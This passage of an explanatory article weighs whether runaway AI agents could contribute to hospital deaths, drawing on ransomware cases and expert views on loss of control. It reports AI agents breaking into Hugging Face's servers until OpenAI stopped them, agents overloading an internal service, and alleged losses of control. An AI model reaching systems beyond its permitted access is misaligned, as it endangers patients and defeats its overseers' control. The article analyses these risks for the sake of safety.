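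The evidence is stronger in the case of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A ransomware attack on the company in June 2024 led the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. It did not find that the patient would otherwise have lived.

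In an Alabama lawsuit, the mother of a baby born at Springhill Medical Center in 2019 alleged that a cyberattack had kept the baby's heart readings from appearing at the nurses' station during labour. The baby was born with brain damage and later died. The hospital denied responsibility.

Individual cases like these probably miss most of the harm. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared death rates in US hospitals during ransomware attacks with those at other times and in other hospitals. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, which mainly insures older people. The estimate depends on statistical adjustment for how ill the patients were, but it suggests that disrupted care does kill patients and that hospitals rarely identify the individual deaths.

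A runaway agent could therefore contribute to a death without gaining access to a ventilator. A week before the Hugging Face break-in, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents caused an outage of one of the company's internal services. If agents overloaded a hospital's blood-test system in the same way, doctors could face the same delays as in London. This seems more likely than a fatal command to a device, because it does not require the last three steps in the table. A better ventilator would not reduce this risk, so a hospital needs a practised way of working without its computers.

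### How experts judge the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

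The Hugging Face break-in, which happened five months after the report came out, does not refute it, because OpenAI was able to regain control by stopping the agents once it understood what they were doing. California's 80 alleged losses of control fit that term only in a much weaker sense. That weaker sense is the one that matters for a patient on a ventilator, who could die if an agent escaped control for ten minutes.

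Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an AI system would have to perform well in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and that a system that followed its instructions without common sense would fail at that earlier stage. This is a good argument about equipment that a hospital chooses to put under an AI's control, but it is weaker for equipment that an agent reaches by itself, because the owner may have had no chance to test the agent, as happened when agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

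Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It is cautiously optimistic that better monitoring and controls, along with continued alignment work, can overcome this kind of risk. That may be right for a specialised AI company, but hospitals also misconfigure their networks and usually have far fewer security staff to find the mistake.

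Others think the danger is close. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and expects many other developers' models to reach comparable abilities soon. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Both are judgements about AI agents in general, not forecasts of deaths in hospitals or laboratories.

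The best-known expert surveys have not covered this scenario. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. These estimates can't be converted into the risk on a single hospital ward, because someone could think extinction almost impossible and still expect an AI agent to contribute to a patient's death within a few years.
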